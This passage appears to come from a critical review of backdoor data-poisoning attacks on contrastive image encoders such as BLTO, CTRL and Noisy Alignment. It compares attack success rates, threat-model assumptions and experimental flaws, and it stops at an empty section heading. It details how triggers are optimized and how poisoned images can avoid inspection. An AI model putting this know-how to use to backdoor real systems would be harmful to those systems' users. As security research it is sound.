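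The last item shows that a training setting can change an attack's success rate without changing accuracy, and that BLTO's 91% on SimCLR is not guaranteed.

A proper test would train SimCLR on one set of poisoned images, with one trigger strength, for different lengths of time, with and without blur, and at several temperatures. If CTRL's success rate followed accuracy across these runs, Sun and colleagues would be right. Until somebody does this, their 32% and the 97.9% are each a result for one training setup.

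BLTO's success rate on this victim was nearly the same in both studies, at 91.3% and 90.8%. In the 2026 test, BLTO was more consistent than CTRL. CTRL did better on SimCLR and SimSiam, but it was much weaker on BYOL and failed completely on MoCo v2 and on ImageNet-100.

### Noisy Alignment, an attack without a surrogate

In the 2026 test, the attack that did best overall was Noisy Alignment, which Chen and colleagues presented at the ICCV conference in 2025. They derived it by asking what an attacker would do with full control over the victim's training. Such an attacker could add a term to the training loss that makes the encoder give triggered images the features of reference images:

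1 − cos( f(x_s ⊕ p), f(x_r) )

Here x_s is the shadow image without its trigger, p is the trigger, ⊕ stands for pasting it on, and x_r is a reference image. Let u be the feature vector of the reference image, with length 1, and v that of the triggered image. Chen and colleagues split v into a part that points along u and a remainder v⊥ at right angles to it:

v = αu + v⊥, so that cos(v, u) = α / √(α² + ‖v⊥‖²).

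If the shadow image shows a panda, v⊥ contains whatever information about the panda remains in the embedding. When α = 0.6 and v⊥ has length 0.8, the cosine is 0.6. Shrinking v⊥ to length 0.2 raises the cosine to 0.95 without changing α. Chen and colleagues call this shrinking noise compression, and they hypothesize that earlier poisoning attacks are weak because they don't achieve it.

The algebra supports this less than it seems to, because contrastive methods compare vectors scaled to length 1. For these vectors, α² + ‖v⊥‖² = 1, so increasing α also shrinks the remainder, and the two are not separate goals. A simpler argument for the same conclusion is that the victim never trains on a triggered panda with SSL-Backdoor, CTRL or BLTO, whereas Noisy Alignment puts triggered pandas into the training data.

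An attacker who can only supply images relies on the side-by-side composites to create this pairing. When one random crop falls in the shadow half and contains the trigger, and the other falls in the reference half, the victim's training treats them as two views of one image and pulls their features together.

Even with the best layout, only a minority of draws give a useful pair, in which one crop lies inside the shadow half and contains the whole trigger while the other lies inside the reference half. With two halves of 224 × 224 pixels, a trigger of 50 × 50, and square crops of equal size, as Chen and colleagues assume in their derivation, the most favorable crops are 137 pixels wide. The first crop then has a 28% chance (87/311) of meeting its condition, and the second has the same chance of meeting its own. Both do so in 8% of draws, or 16% if the crops may swap roles. Over the 300 epochs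 that Chen and colleagues used for training, each composite would produce at most about 47 useful pairs.

That was enough for high success rates on ImageNet-100 with 0.5% of the images poisoned:

| Victim | Noisy Alignment | BLTO | Same pairs fed directly into training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 84.8% | 45.1% | 97.3% |
| BYOL | 71.4% | 77.6% | 98.5% |
| SimSiam | 97.1% | 31.6% | 96.1% |
| SimCLR | 64.8% | 51.0% | 97.7% |

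In the last column, the attacker controls training and supplies a triggered shadow image and a reference image as a matching pair. Depending instead on random crops that happen to work lowers the success rate by 33 points for SimCLR but doesn't lower it for SimSiam.

On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment succeeded 72.6% to 85.6% of the time. BLTO's raw rates were higher, at about 99%, but a clean encoder would already account for most of that. (Chen and colleagues again give the poisoning rate as 0.5%, but the roughly 2,500 images they poisoned would be 5% of CIFAR-10's training set.) In further tests, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time with only 0.2% of the images poisoned. With four target categories at once, each with its own trigger, it succeeded at least 92.7% of the time.

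Dai and colleagues got even better results on ImageNet-100, with success rates of nearly 100% on SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam and about 85% on MoCo v2. The SimCLR result is about 35 points above the original figure. They may have poisoned more images, since they used a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10. The success rate also fluctuated during training, but Noisy Alignment did better than BLTO on a dataset where BLTO had been less effective.

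The drawback is that the poisoned images look wrong, with a seam between two unrelated pictures and a colorful patch in one half. Dai and colleagues measured an SSIM of only 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on ImageNet-100, compared with 0.95 and 0.83 for BLTO. Chen and colleagues replaced the patch with a fainter pattern blended into the image and got a slightly higher success rate, 88.2% versus 82.3%, but the seam and the mismatched halves remain.

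This matters more if somebody inspects the images. Probably nobody will inspect a huge unlabeled collection, and the web already contains many collages and before-and-after pictures. In a smaller, hand-curated dataset, a few hundred composites with the same colored square would be easy to spot, while BLTO's poisoned images of trucks would still look like trucks. Inspection also matters once the system is in use, because Noisy Alignment in its standard form needs a visible patch on every image the attacker wants misclassified.

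An attacker therefore doesn't need a surrogate to reach a high success rate. The argument for using one is that it can make an attack reliable while keeping the changes to the images faint. CTRL's changes are fainter than BLTO's on ImageNet-100, but it works on only some victims. Noisy Alignment works on all the victims tested, but any careful viewer would notice its changes. Of the six attacks in the 2026 test, only BLTO combined faint changes with a high success rate on every victim. On CIFAR-10, much of that success was probably due to a perturbation that also fools clean encoders.

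## Why does the optimized trigger work?

There are two possible reasons why a victim's encoder places BLTO's triggered cats among the trucks. The encoder may have learned from the poisoned trucks to associate the trigger with trucks, which would make the attack a backdoor. Or the generator may have found adversarial perturbations that make a cat resemble a truck to most encoders, including those trained on clean data. Sun and colleagues attribute their results to a learned association, but many of their measurements would be similar if the trigger were mainly an adversarial perturbation.

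### What the outer step can do without poison

If the surrogate were trained on clean data, the outer step would be an ordinary adversarial attack, much like TTP. Because the outer step omits a gradient term, it rewards any change that the current surrogate responds to, whether or not a victim model could easily learn it.

A simplified calculation shows how effective a faint change can be. Suppose an encoder's "truck" feature were a weighted sum of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image, scaled from 0 to 1, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. The bound of 8/255 allows each value to change by about 0.0314. If the generator raises every value with a positive weight and lowers all the others, the feature rises by

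0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the typical effect is

0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017.

Choosing the signs well makes the same faint change about 55 times as effective, even without poisoned data. Real encoders aren't weighted sums, and a perturbation fitted to one encoder may fail on another. But encoders trained on similar images can share weaknesses, and a generator trained against many of them would tend to find the shared ones.

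### Removing one stage

Sun and colleagues made two weaker versions of the trigger for CIFAR-10, each missing one of the two stages, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on poisoned victim models.

| How they made the trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop and outer step | 91.27% | 97.17% | 84.63% |
| Outer step only | 71.98% | 60.13% | 17.44% |
| Inner loop only | 12.84% | 11.97% | 12.01% |

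(The main comparison lists 94.78% for BYOL.)

Without the outer step, the generator keeps its random starting weights, and the success rate is barely above the 10% expected by chance. So poisoning 500 truck images with an arbitrary faint pattern isn't enough. This is a problem for any explanation in which the encoder simply learns whatever the poisoned images have in common, but it doesn't show why an optimized pattern does better.

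Leaving out the inner loop lowers the success rate by 19 points for SimCLR, 37 for BYOL and 67 for SimSiam. Sun and colleagues conclude that a trigger has to adapt to contrastive training on poisoned data. But by training and restarting the surrogate, the inner loop also exposes the generator to many different encoders, and a perturbation that works on all of them is more likely to work on an encoder outside that set. That would raise the success rate even if the victim learned nothing from the poisoned data.

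The size of the drop also depends on which encoder the generator trained against when there was no inner loop, which the paper doesn't specify. An encoder with random weights would be a much weaker baseline than one already trained on clean images.

A third version could separate the two effects of the inner loop. The attacker would train and restart the surrogate as usual, but only on clean images. If the resulting trigger worked as well as BLTO's, the variety of encoders would explain the gain. If it did much worse, training the surrogate on poisoned images would also matter.

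### A trigger designed for supervised learning

Sun and colleagues also tested Narcissus, a 2022 attack on supervised learning that optimizes a trigger to carry features of the target category. They used a single pattern for all images and let it change each color value by up to 32 out of 255, four times BLTO's limit. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 73.01% of the time with SimCLR, 58.64% with BYOL and 3.48% with SimSiam.

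The first two rates are within two points of those for BLTO without its inner loop, and both triggers did badly on SimSiam. This supports the view that simulating contrastive training makes a trigger more reliable. The comparison is weaker evidence about the cause, because Narcissus, unlike BLTO, also uses one pattern for every image and was designed for labeled data. Narcissus also has a larger bound, but that should have helped it.

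The 3.48% is oddly low. A trigger with no effect would score about 10% if the test set included its 1,000 real trucks, as the rates for encoders without a backdoor suggest it did. Either Narcissus made most of the trucks unrecognizable as trucks, or Sun and colleagues counted differently in this test.

### The same trigger on a clean encoder

The decisive control is to test the finished trigger on an encoder trained on clean data. The attack success rate would be at chance if the trigger were purely a backdoor, and about as high as on a poisoned encoder if it were purely an adversarial perturbation.

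It is unclear whether Sun and colleagues ran this control. They list chance-level success rates for encoders without a backdoor, but only as a reference and without naming a trigger. They define the success rate on "backdoored inputs", which suggests that the test images carried a trigger, but a chance-level rate would fit either a missing trigger or an ineffective one.

Chen and colleagues attribute the trigger's high success rate on clean CIFAR-10 encoders to "strong target-class semantics" in BLTO's poisoned images, meaning that the generator adds features of the target class to them.

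This control changes how one might read the missing-stage experiment. For SimSiam on CIFAR-10, the available rates are:

| Trigger | Encoder trained on clean data | Encoder trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Outer step only | Not reported | 17.44% (Sun and colleagues) |
| Both stages | 81.4% (Chen and colleagues) | 84.63% (Sun and colleagues), 99.1% (Chen and colleagues) |

The inner loop raised the rate in the right-hand column from 17.44% to 84.63%. If the 81.4% also held for Sun and colleagues' encoders, a victim trained without any poison would show nearly the same rate. The inner loop would then have helped mostly by producing a better adversarial perturbation. This comparison is uncertain because it combines two studies. Chen and colleagues' SimSiam encoders were about 70% accurate, compared with 90% for Sun and colleagues' encoders, and an adversarial perturbation might transfer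 less well to the more accurate encoders.

Poisoning still achieved 92% to 95% of the possible gain over a clean encoder on CIFAR-10 across the four training methods, and 25% to 68% on ImageNet-100. But many of the CIFAR-10 images that the trigger alone had not moved into the truck region may have been close to it, so a weak learned link might have been enough to move them in.

Both effects also appeared in a similar experiment in supervised learning. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), the attacker uses a surrogate classifier to compute a separate perturbation for each image, with the same bound of 8/255. The researchers compared a classifier trained on clean data with one trained on data containing 1% poison.

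| Surrogate used to make the trigger | ASR, clean classifier | ASR, poisoned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.89% | 81.57% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.80% | 84.06% |
| ResNet18 | 61.36% | 96.82% |
| PreResNet18 | 75.52% | 96.52% |

The attacked classifier was a PreResNet18. Without poisoning, the perturbation worked best when the surrogate was also a PreResNet18. Poisoning added 34 points on average, but only 21 with that surrogate.

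*Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) cites an argument that would explain such combinations. It holds that trained networks already have weaknesses, and that strengthening one of them is easier than implanting a new one. In BLTO, the generator would then find a pattern that encoders already tend to confuse with trucks, and the poisoned trucks would make this confusion more common, so the two explanations are compatible. However, the 2024 attack *COMBAT* shows that in supervised learning a backdoor can work well without exploiting an existing weakness, since its generator had to avoid fooling a clean classifier.

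The control can't determine why a poisoned encoder misreads a particular image. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that standard adversarial attacks often reach the target category of a backdoored model, but their success rate doesn't show whether they used the backdoor or an unrelated weakness. The paper therefore guides its own search by the model's features rather than its final output. Similarly, a cat image with the trigger that fools a clean encoder might fool a poisoned one because of a learned link. Subtracting the clean encoder's success rate from the poisoned encoder's therefore measures only what poisoning adds overall.

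### Normalized similarity

To show where triggered images end up in feature space, Sun and colleagues averaged their feature vectors to get a center, C_trigger, and did the same for clean images of each category. The normalized similarity is

S_N = cos(C_trigger, C_truck) / average over all ten categories k of cos(C_trigger, C_k).

Suppose the triggered center has a cosine of 0.9 with the truck center and 0.3 with each of the other nine. The average is (0.9 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.36, so S_N = 0.9 / 0.36 = 2.5. If all ten cosines were equal, S_N would be 1.

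S_N depends on the denominator as much as the numerator. With the same cosine of 0.9 for trucks but 0.6 for the other categories, S_N falls to 0.9 / 0.63, or about 1.4. An encoder that separates categories well can therefore produce a higher score even if the triggered images are no closer to the trucks. The ratio also becomes unreliable if some cosines are negative and the average approaches zero. This would not happen if Sun and colleagues measured similarity on the output of a standard ResNet, which has no negative entries.

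Bi-Level Trigger Optimization Against Contrastive Image Encoders tracked each trigger's normalized similarity and success rate over 800 epochs of SimCLR training on CIFAR-10. The two fixed triggers never reached a high normalized similarity and had low success rates, while BLTO did better on both measures. In a two-dimensional map of the features, BLTO's triggered images also overlapped with the truck images.

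These measurements confirm that the attack achieves its optimization objective. They aren't independent evidence of why it succeeds, because a classifier that relies on nearby features will label an image a truck once the image's features are close to those of trucks. An adversarial perturbation would also bring the features close, without poisoning. Showing that poisoning caused the shift would require the same curve for BLTO's trigger on an encoder trained on clean data.

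The reported temperature setting also conflicts with another result. Sun and colleagues say they used a SimCLR temperature of 0.2 in this experiment, but when they varied the temperature in a separate test, BLTO's success rate at 0.2 was only 12.22%. Some other setting may have differed, or one of the reported values may be wrong.

### Alignment and uniformity during training

Sun and colleagues also tracked the alignment and uniformity losses on the poisoned images alone. These losses measure how closely two views of an image match and how evenly different images spread out. During SimCLR training, BLTO had a lower alignment loss and a clearly higher uniformity loss than the two fixed triggers. The curves for BYOL and SimSiam showed a similar pattern.

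A high uniformity loss means that the poisoned images lie close together. If every pair of feature vectors has the same cosine c, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2c, and with t = 2 the loss is

log exp(−2 (2 − 2c)) = −4 (1 − c).

For vectors at right angles, c = 0 and the loss is −4. For vectors with a cosine of 0.9, it rises to −0.4.

BLTO's poisoned images match well across views and form a tight group. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the trigger withstands uniformity, partly because its pattern can vary from image to image. The tight group is consistent with the trigger withstanding uniformity, but it doesn't support the claim that variation helps. An identical trigger on every image would also pull the images together if the encoder gave it enough weight, and variation should, if anything, make them easier to spread out.

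The low alignment loss also has more than one possible explanation. The encoder may have learned to associate the trigger with trucks. The trigger may also survive cropping and recoloring, so that both views contain it, or it may already look like a truck and so not conflict with the rest of the picture.

For an attack to succeed, triggered images must cluster in the right part of the embedding space, not just close together. Dai and colleagues found that triggered images cluster densely whatever they originally show, even in attacks with low success rates. They propose using this clustering as a watermark to test whether somebody trained an encoder on a protected dataset.

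### What the trigger seems to contain

Sun and colleagues claim that the trigger captures "global semantics", that is, meaningful content spread across the whole image. They say this protects it from cropping and blurring, brings triggered images closer to the target category and lets the pattern adapt to each image. In their test, adding blur hardly changed BLTO's success rate on ImageNet-100. This supports the robustness claim but doesn't show that the pattern is meaningful, since a meaningless pattern could also be robust to blur.

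Their only visual evidence is a single picture with tentacle-like shapes. They say the shapes match the content of the original image, but tentacles are also typical of the target, the nautilus. If the generator drew similar tentacles on a picture of a bus, the pattern would be specific to the target category and not to the image. That would fit Chen and colleagues' explanation of why the trigger works on clean encoders.

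One could test this by adding the perturbation made for one picture to a different picture. If a perturbation made for a cat picture worked equally well on a ship picture, adapting the pattern to each image would matter little, but if it worked only on the cat picture, the generator would be using the content of the picture.

### Entangled features

The best evidence that contrastive encoders can learn a real link between a trigger and a category comes from a different trigger. In their comparison of supervised and contrastive backdoors, Li and colleagues used fixed wave patterns like those of CTRL. The same patterns could be used for any category, so there is little reason to expect a clean encoder to confuse them with a particular one. Yet after SimCLR training on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time.

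The entanglement ratio measures how thoroughly poisoned and clean images mix in feature space. A group's ratio is its share of the nearest neighbors of clean images from the target category. If 3 of 10 neighbors are poisoned images, the ratio for the poisoned group is 30%. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, the poisoned images and the other clean images of the target category each had a ratio of about 31%. In the supervised attacks, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbors than images of unrelated categories.

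The poisoned images in these attacks were pictures of the target category, so some mixing would occur even if the encoder ignored the trigger, but the high success rate shows that it did not. Li and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the features of an image with and without the trigger, which indicates how much of the original content the encoder retains. As they strengthened the trigger in the supervised attack, the mutual information soon fell to its minimum, while the success rate stayed near 100%. In the contrastive attacks it fell gradually, and the attacks worked best while some of the original content remained. They argue that the trigger connects the poisoned images to one another, while the remaining content connects them to the target category.

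They also cut a SimCLR encoder off at different depths and trained a classifier on the output at each point.

| Where they cut the encoder | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, block 1 | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Layer 3, block 2 | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Layer 4, block 1 | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Layer 4, block 2 | 83.1% | 86.4% |

The trigger had little effect in the early layers and became more effective as the encoder's features got better at distinguishing categories. This suggests that the encoder processes the trigger along with the ordinary content of the image. An adversarial perturbation could also become more effective in deeper layers, so the same table for BLTO would not identify the cause unless it also included a clean encoder.

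Li and colleagues did not test BLTO, but their results make it plausible that its victim encoders also learn a link from the poisoned trucks or nautiluses. Such a link is the most likely source of the 23 to 47 points that poisoning added on ImageNet-100.

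## What must the attacker know and control?

Sun and colleagues assume that BLTO's attacker does not know the victim's training method, encoder architecture, hyperparameters or data distribution. The attacker controls a small part of the training data and can collect images of the target category from public sources. In the main experiments, though, the attacker's surrogate closely matches the victim's setup. It trains on the victim's own dataset, has the same architecture and uses the same augmentations with blur added.

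Such guesses matter while the attacker optimizes the trigger. The attacker also has to get poisoned images into the victim's training data and, later, change the images the finished system receives.

| | Stated threat model | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Unknown | SimSiam surrogate against SimSiam, BYOL and SimCLR victims |
| Architecture | Unknown | Same as the victim's |
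| Augmentations | Unknown, by implication | The victim's, at the same strengths, plus blur |
| Clean training images | Unknown distribution | All of the victim's clean images |
| Reference images | From public sources | From the victim's dataset |
| Access to training data | A small portion | The attacker replaces 1% of the images |
| Access to test images | Implied | The attacker can alter every test image digitally |

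The threat model mentions reference images but doesn't explain where the attacker gets the surrogate's 49,500 other images. Dai and colleagues explicitly assume that the reference images belong to the victim's dataset and that the attacker knows what they show, even though the dataset has no labels. Because the references come from the same collection as the victim's other truck images, the generator's target center should also suit those images. Photographs from an image search might have different framing or backgrounds, which could shift that center.

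### Replacing images or adding them

Sun and colleagues replace 500 truck images in CIFAR-10 with copies that contain the trigger. Outside an experiment, this would require write access to the victim's dataset or control over the websites that host those images. An attacker who only publishes images, as in the scenario of Saha and colleagues, can add poisoned images but can't remove clean ones. Chen and colleagues point out that training data scraped from the web often gets no manual review, which makes it easier to add images but not to remove them.

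To reach a poisoning rate of 1% by adding images to CIFAR-10, the attacker needs n images such that n / (50,000 + n) = 0.01, which gives about 505. The victim then has 5,000 clean trucks instead of 4,500, a small difference. With 100 categories, the difference is much larger:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Size of the target category | Share poisoned by replacing | Share poisoned by adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
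| CIFAR-10 | 500 trucks | 5,000 | 10% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 apples | 500 | 100% | 50% |
| ImageNet-100 | 1,300 nautiluses | About 1,300 | About 100% | About 50% |

The columns on the right are calculated from the dataset sizes. If a dataset has C categories of equal size and the attacker replaces a share P of all images, the share of the target category that carries the trigger is C × P. The full ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a rate of 1% would require ten times as many images from the target category as the dataset contains. An attacker who only replaced images could reach at most 0.1%.

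### Why the remaining clean images matter

Clean target images can weaken the attack. SimCLR and MoCo v2 train the encoder to tell different images apart. When a poisoned truck and a clean truck are in the same comparison, the trigger is one of the features that distinguish them, so training encourages the encoder to separate them by it. If the data contains no clean apples, the trigger and the fruit always appear together, so this never happens for apples. It is unclear how much this matters for BLTO, but PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder failed in the 2026 re-test, and Dai and colleagues blame the thousands of clean trucks in the data.

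BLTO did worse on ImageNet-100 when Chen and colleagues left about half of the target category clean, but their encoders also differed from those of Sun and colleagues, so the available results don't separate the effect of the clean images from other influences.

Sun and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for a BYOL victim on CIFAR-10, up to about 1.2%. The attack succeeded more often as the poisoning rate rose, but the vertical axis of their plot starts at 60%, so even the lowest poisoning rate they plotted apparently gave a success rate above 60%. This would fit a trigger that already works on clean encoders. The experiment is little help in estimating how many images an attacker would have to control on a dataset where success depends more on the poison.

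Poisoning a whole category could also make the encoder worse at recognizing that category without the trigger, and the published accuracy figures would barely show it. Apples make up 1% of the CIFAR-100 test images, so misclassifying every clean apple would lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. Sun and colleagues report no separate accuracy for the target category.

### A different training method

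In the main comparison, the triggers used against BYOL and SimCLR victims came from a surrogate trained with a different method, SimSiam. Sun and colleagues then repeated the trigger search on CIFAR-10 with other surrogates. The table lists attack success rates (ASR), with italics where the surrogate and victim use the same method.

| Surrogate | SimCLR victim | BYOL victim | SimSiam victim |
|---|---|---|---|
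| SimSiam | 91.27% | 94.78% | *84.63%* |
| BYOL | 71.95% | *76.40%* | 74.08% |
| SimCLR | *91.45%* | 78.58% | 87.62% |

Knowing the victim's method would have helped the attacker little. Against BYOL victims, the SimSiam surrogate did best and the BYOL surrogate did worst. Against SimSiam victims, the SimCLR surrogate did slightly better than the SimSiam one. The matching surrogate did best only against SimCLR victims, and its lead of 0.18 points is well within the variation one would expect from retraining.

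The attacker's choice of surrogate matters more than whether it matches the victim. Triggers optimized with BYOL as the surrogate averaged 74% across the three victims, compared with 86% for SimCLR and 90% for SimSiam. An attacker could discover this gap without any information about the victim, by training a few test encoders.

Sun and colleagues also varied the training settings of a SimCLR victim model. Halving the batch size gave an attack success rate of 90.88%, and doubling it gave 89.39%. Halving the learning rate gave 91.80%, and doubling it gave 92.54%. All four rates are within two percentage points of the rate at the default settings.

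### A probable mix-up of two tables

Two implausible results came up earlier: BLTO's success rate of 12.22% at a SimCLR temperature of 0.2, the value Sun and colleagues give for another of their experiments, and a rate of 90.88% on MoCo for an encoder with no backdoor. They stand in neighboring tables, one for SimCLR's temperature and one for MoCo victims. Exchanging the contents of the two tables removes both problems:

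| Setting | ASR as printed | ASR after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, temperature 0.1 | 10.18% | 90.88% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 12.22% | 91.27% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.5 | 26.81% | 95.54% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.8 | 81.92% | 96.84% |
| MoCo, no backdoor | 90.88% | 10.18% |
| MoCo, SSL-Backdoor | 91.27% | 12.22% |
| MoCo, CTRL | 95.54% | 26.81% |
| MoCo, BLTO | 96.84% | 81.92% |

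The strongest evidence is the default SimCLR result of 90.10% accuracy and 91.27% success. It appears in the batch size and learning rate tables, as expected, because those tests include the default setting. However, it is missing from the printed temperature table and appears in the MoCo table as the result for SSL-Backdoor. Exchanging the two tables' values puts it at a temperature of 0.2.

This is an inference, not a published correction. The numbers are the same in Sun and colleagues' PDF and in a web version made from the paper's source files, so a conversion error can't explain them. The figure 90.88% also appears in the batch-size table, and this coincidence remains unexplained.

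If the inference is right, BLTO's success rate on MoCo is 81.92%, lower than the printed figure but still well above the rates for the two fixed triggers. The victim's temperature would also have fairly little effect on the attack. The printed numbers would then not be evidence that a low temperature defeats BLTO, or that temperature explains the conflicting results for CTRL. CTRL's rate on MoCo would drop from 95.54% to 26.81%, which is closer to its failure on MoCo v2 in the 2026 re-test.

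### A different architecture

To test the attack across architectures on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues optimized the trigger using a ResNet-18 surrogate and SimSiam, then attacked SimCLR victims with eight architectures. The success rate ranged from 86.75% for RegNetY to 93.42% for RegNetX. Compact networks such as MobileNet-V2 and SqueezeNet were about as vulnerable as the larger ResNets. Seven victims differed from the surrogate in both training method and architecture, and the attack worked about as well on them as on the ResNet-18 victim.

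All eight are convolutional networks, which apply small filters at every position in an image. A vision transformer instead divides the image into patches and combines information from all of them. When Sun and colleagues used a ResNet-34 surrogate on ImageNet-100, the trigger succeeded 82.66% of the time on a small vision transformer and 96.45% on a ResNet-34.

That 14-point drop is the clearest sign in the paper that architecture matters, but it comes from a single pair of encoders. The transformer was also less accurate on clean images (63.39% compared with 71.33%), so the two encoders differed in more than architecture. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret, because a perturbation that fools clean encoders can transfer between architectures even without poisoning.

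### Added blur

BLTO's success on ImageNet-100 hardly changed, from 98.58% to 99.13%, when a SimSiam victim added blur to its augmentations. The attacker's search includes blur by default, so adding it makes the victim's augmentations match the surrogate's exactly. The result therefore doesn't show how BLTO handles an augmentation the attacker didn't expect.

The result shows that planning for blur works, since CTRL, whose design doesn't account for it, fell to chance. It doesn't show what happens when the victim uses a transformation the attacker left out. The surrogate and the victim use the same settings for cropping, mirroring, recoloring and graying, including their strengths and probabilities. Sun and colleagues report no test in which the victim rotates images, covers parts of them or crops much more tightly than the surrogate.

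### Mixed training data

To test the attack on an unfamiliar data distribution, Sun and colleagues trained the victim on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They poisoned only CIFAR-10 images and kept the poisoning rate at 1% of the whole mixture, so the poisoned share of the CIFAR-10 images grows as their share of the mixture shrinks. If CIFAR-10 images make up a share r of the mixture and a tenth of them are trucks, the trigger is on 0.01 / (0.1r) = 0.1/r of those trucks.

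| CIFAR-10 images in the mixture | CIFAR-10 trucks with the trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 91.27% |
| 50% | 20% | 96.87% |
| 25% | 40% | 95.73% |
| 1% | 100% | 99.42% |

The formula doesn't work for the last row, because an ordinary sample containing 1% CIFAR-10 images would have too few trucks. Taken literally, the description means every CIFAR-10 image in that mixture is poisoned. In a set of 50,000, that would be 500 triggered trucks and 49,500 images from CIFAR-100. The victim's training set would contain no clean CIFAR-10 images, although CIFAR-100 has a category for pickup trucks.

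The surrounding data becomes less familiar in this test, which should make the attack harder. But fewer clean trucks also remain, which probably makes it easier. The second effect may have outweighed the first, so the higher success rates don't show that unfamiliar data is harmless to the attack. Keeping the poisoned share of trucks at 10% in every mixture would separate the two effects.

The shift is also fairly mild, because both datasets contain 32 × 32 photographs of everyday objects and animals drawn from the same larger collection. The mismatch would be much bigger if an attacker optimized a trigger on CIFAR-10 and the victim's data were medical scans or satellite pictures. Without a success rate for encoders trained on clean mixtures, one also can't tell how much the poison contributed.

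### Does the classifier's data have to match?

The victim may train the final classifier on different images from those used for the encoder. Zhang, Wang and colleagues object in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (CVPR 2025) that BLTO and CTRL rely on these two datasets having matching distributions, and treat this as a reason to prefer their own attack, INACTIVE.

Their paper does not test BLTO on mismatched data. It lists BLTO only with CIFAR-10 in both stages, and the numbers are identical to those that Sun and colleagues published. Zhang and colleagues did plant CTRL's trigger with another attack method and try six combinations of encoder and classifier datasets. The success rate was 97.95% on one combination but averaged only 29.32%, compared with 99.09% for INACTIVE. Because the attacker controlled training in these tests, they provide some evidence about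 CTRL's pattern but not about CTRL as a poisoning attack.

INACTIVE avoids the need for matching data by making stronger assumptions. Its attacker starts with a clean trained encoder, knows the training method and augmentations, and retrains the encoder to add the backdoor. The attacker also chooses a downstream task and collects reference images for a category in it. BLTO's attacker also collects reference images, but doesn't know how the victim trains the encoder and can't retrain it. INACTIVE would therefore work for somebody who publishes a pretrained encoder, but not for somebody who can only supply images.

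The classifier's data may not match the encoder's because the images look different or because the target category is missing. If a victim used an encoder with a truck backdoor to read house numbers, a triggered image would still get features like those of trucks. The classifier would then assign it to whichever digit has the most similar features. The attacker could probably cause errors but couldn't choose the digit.

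Sun and colleagues partly address the first problem. They trained encoders on poisoned CIFAR-10 and classifiers on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten categories. BLTO succeeded 94.74% of the time with SimCLR, 96.19% with BYOL and 87.55% with SimSiam. These rates are one to four percentage points higher than on CIFAR-10, although clean accuracy was only 77% to 80%.

The paper describes the two datasets as not overlapping. They share no images, but nine of their ten categories are the same, including trucks. The test shows that the attack can still work when the photographs change, but it doesn't resolve the missing-category problem. It also has no clean encoder for comparison, so the trigger might have worked on STL-10 without poisoning.

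Dai and colleagues provide further evidence from their work on watermarks. They trained encoders on poisoned CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned them on STL-10 or on ImageNette, ten ImageNet categories that include garbage trucks. For each model they computed

Δ = S′ − S,

where S′ is the average cosine similarity among the outputs for triggered images and S the same average for clean images. If the trigger pulls images together, Δ is positive.

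With the classifier's probabilities as outputs, BLTO's Δ for a SimCLR encoder was 0.17 after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, 0.30 on STL-10 and 0.33 on ImageNette. CTRL's Δ was 0.31 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.10 on STL-10 and 0.12 on ImageNette. So Zhang and colleagues' objection seems to fit CTRL better than BLTO. Dai and colleagues suggest that BLTO's trigger lasts because it is closely tied to the target category's features, but they don't test this.

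A high Δ doesn't mean that the attack succeeds, because Δ measures clustering, not which category the images end up in. The results for the final labels suggest fairly low success. Two matching labels have a similarity of 1, and two different labels have a similarity of 0. If clean images are spread evenly over nine categories, S is about 0.11. BLTO's largest Δ on STL-10 was 0.21, which makes S′ about 0.32. S′ can't be lower than the square of any label's share of the triggered images, so if 95% of them had received the same label, S′ would be at least 0.90. At 0.32, no label can account for more than about 57% of them.

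That is far below the rates Sun and colleagues report for STL-10. The mismatch doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Δ was just as small when the classifier also used CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor, or the test images may have been less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. Dai and colleagues give no success rates for these models, so the STL-10 result from 2024 has no direct replication.

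### Changing images at test time

BLTO's generator computes a separate perturbation for each image, so the attacker must have the image before the system processes it and change it digitally. This is easy for someone who uploads their own photographs to a website, but much harder if the system reads images directly from a camera the attacker can't access. SSL-Backdoor's patch could in principle be a printed sticker, but BLTO's faint changes cover the whole image and depend on what it shows, which the attacker can't know until the camera takes it.

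A service might resize an uploaded image or compress it as a JPEG before it reaches the encoder, and both operations alter small differences between pixels. The generator is trained to make triggers that survive cropping, recoloring and blur, so its trigger may also tolerate some resizing and compression. Zhang and colleagues tested INACTIVE with JPEG compression and two kinds of noise, but Sun and colleagues report no such test for BLTO.

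On CIFAR-10, the ability to change test images may be nearly all the attacker needs. Chen and colleagues' results imply that poisoning added only 9 to 18 percentage points to the trigger's success rate on clean encoders. An attacker who can't insert any training images, but has suitable images for training the surrogate, could still run the search, add the trigger to test images and succeed most of the time. On ImageNet-100, this attacker would do much worse, with implied success rates between about 9% and 31%.

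### What nobody has tested

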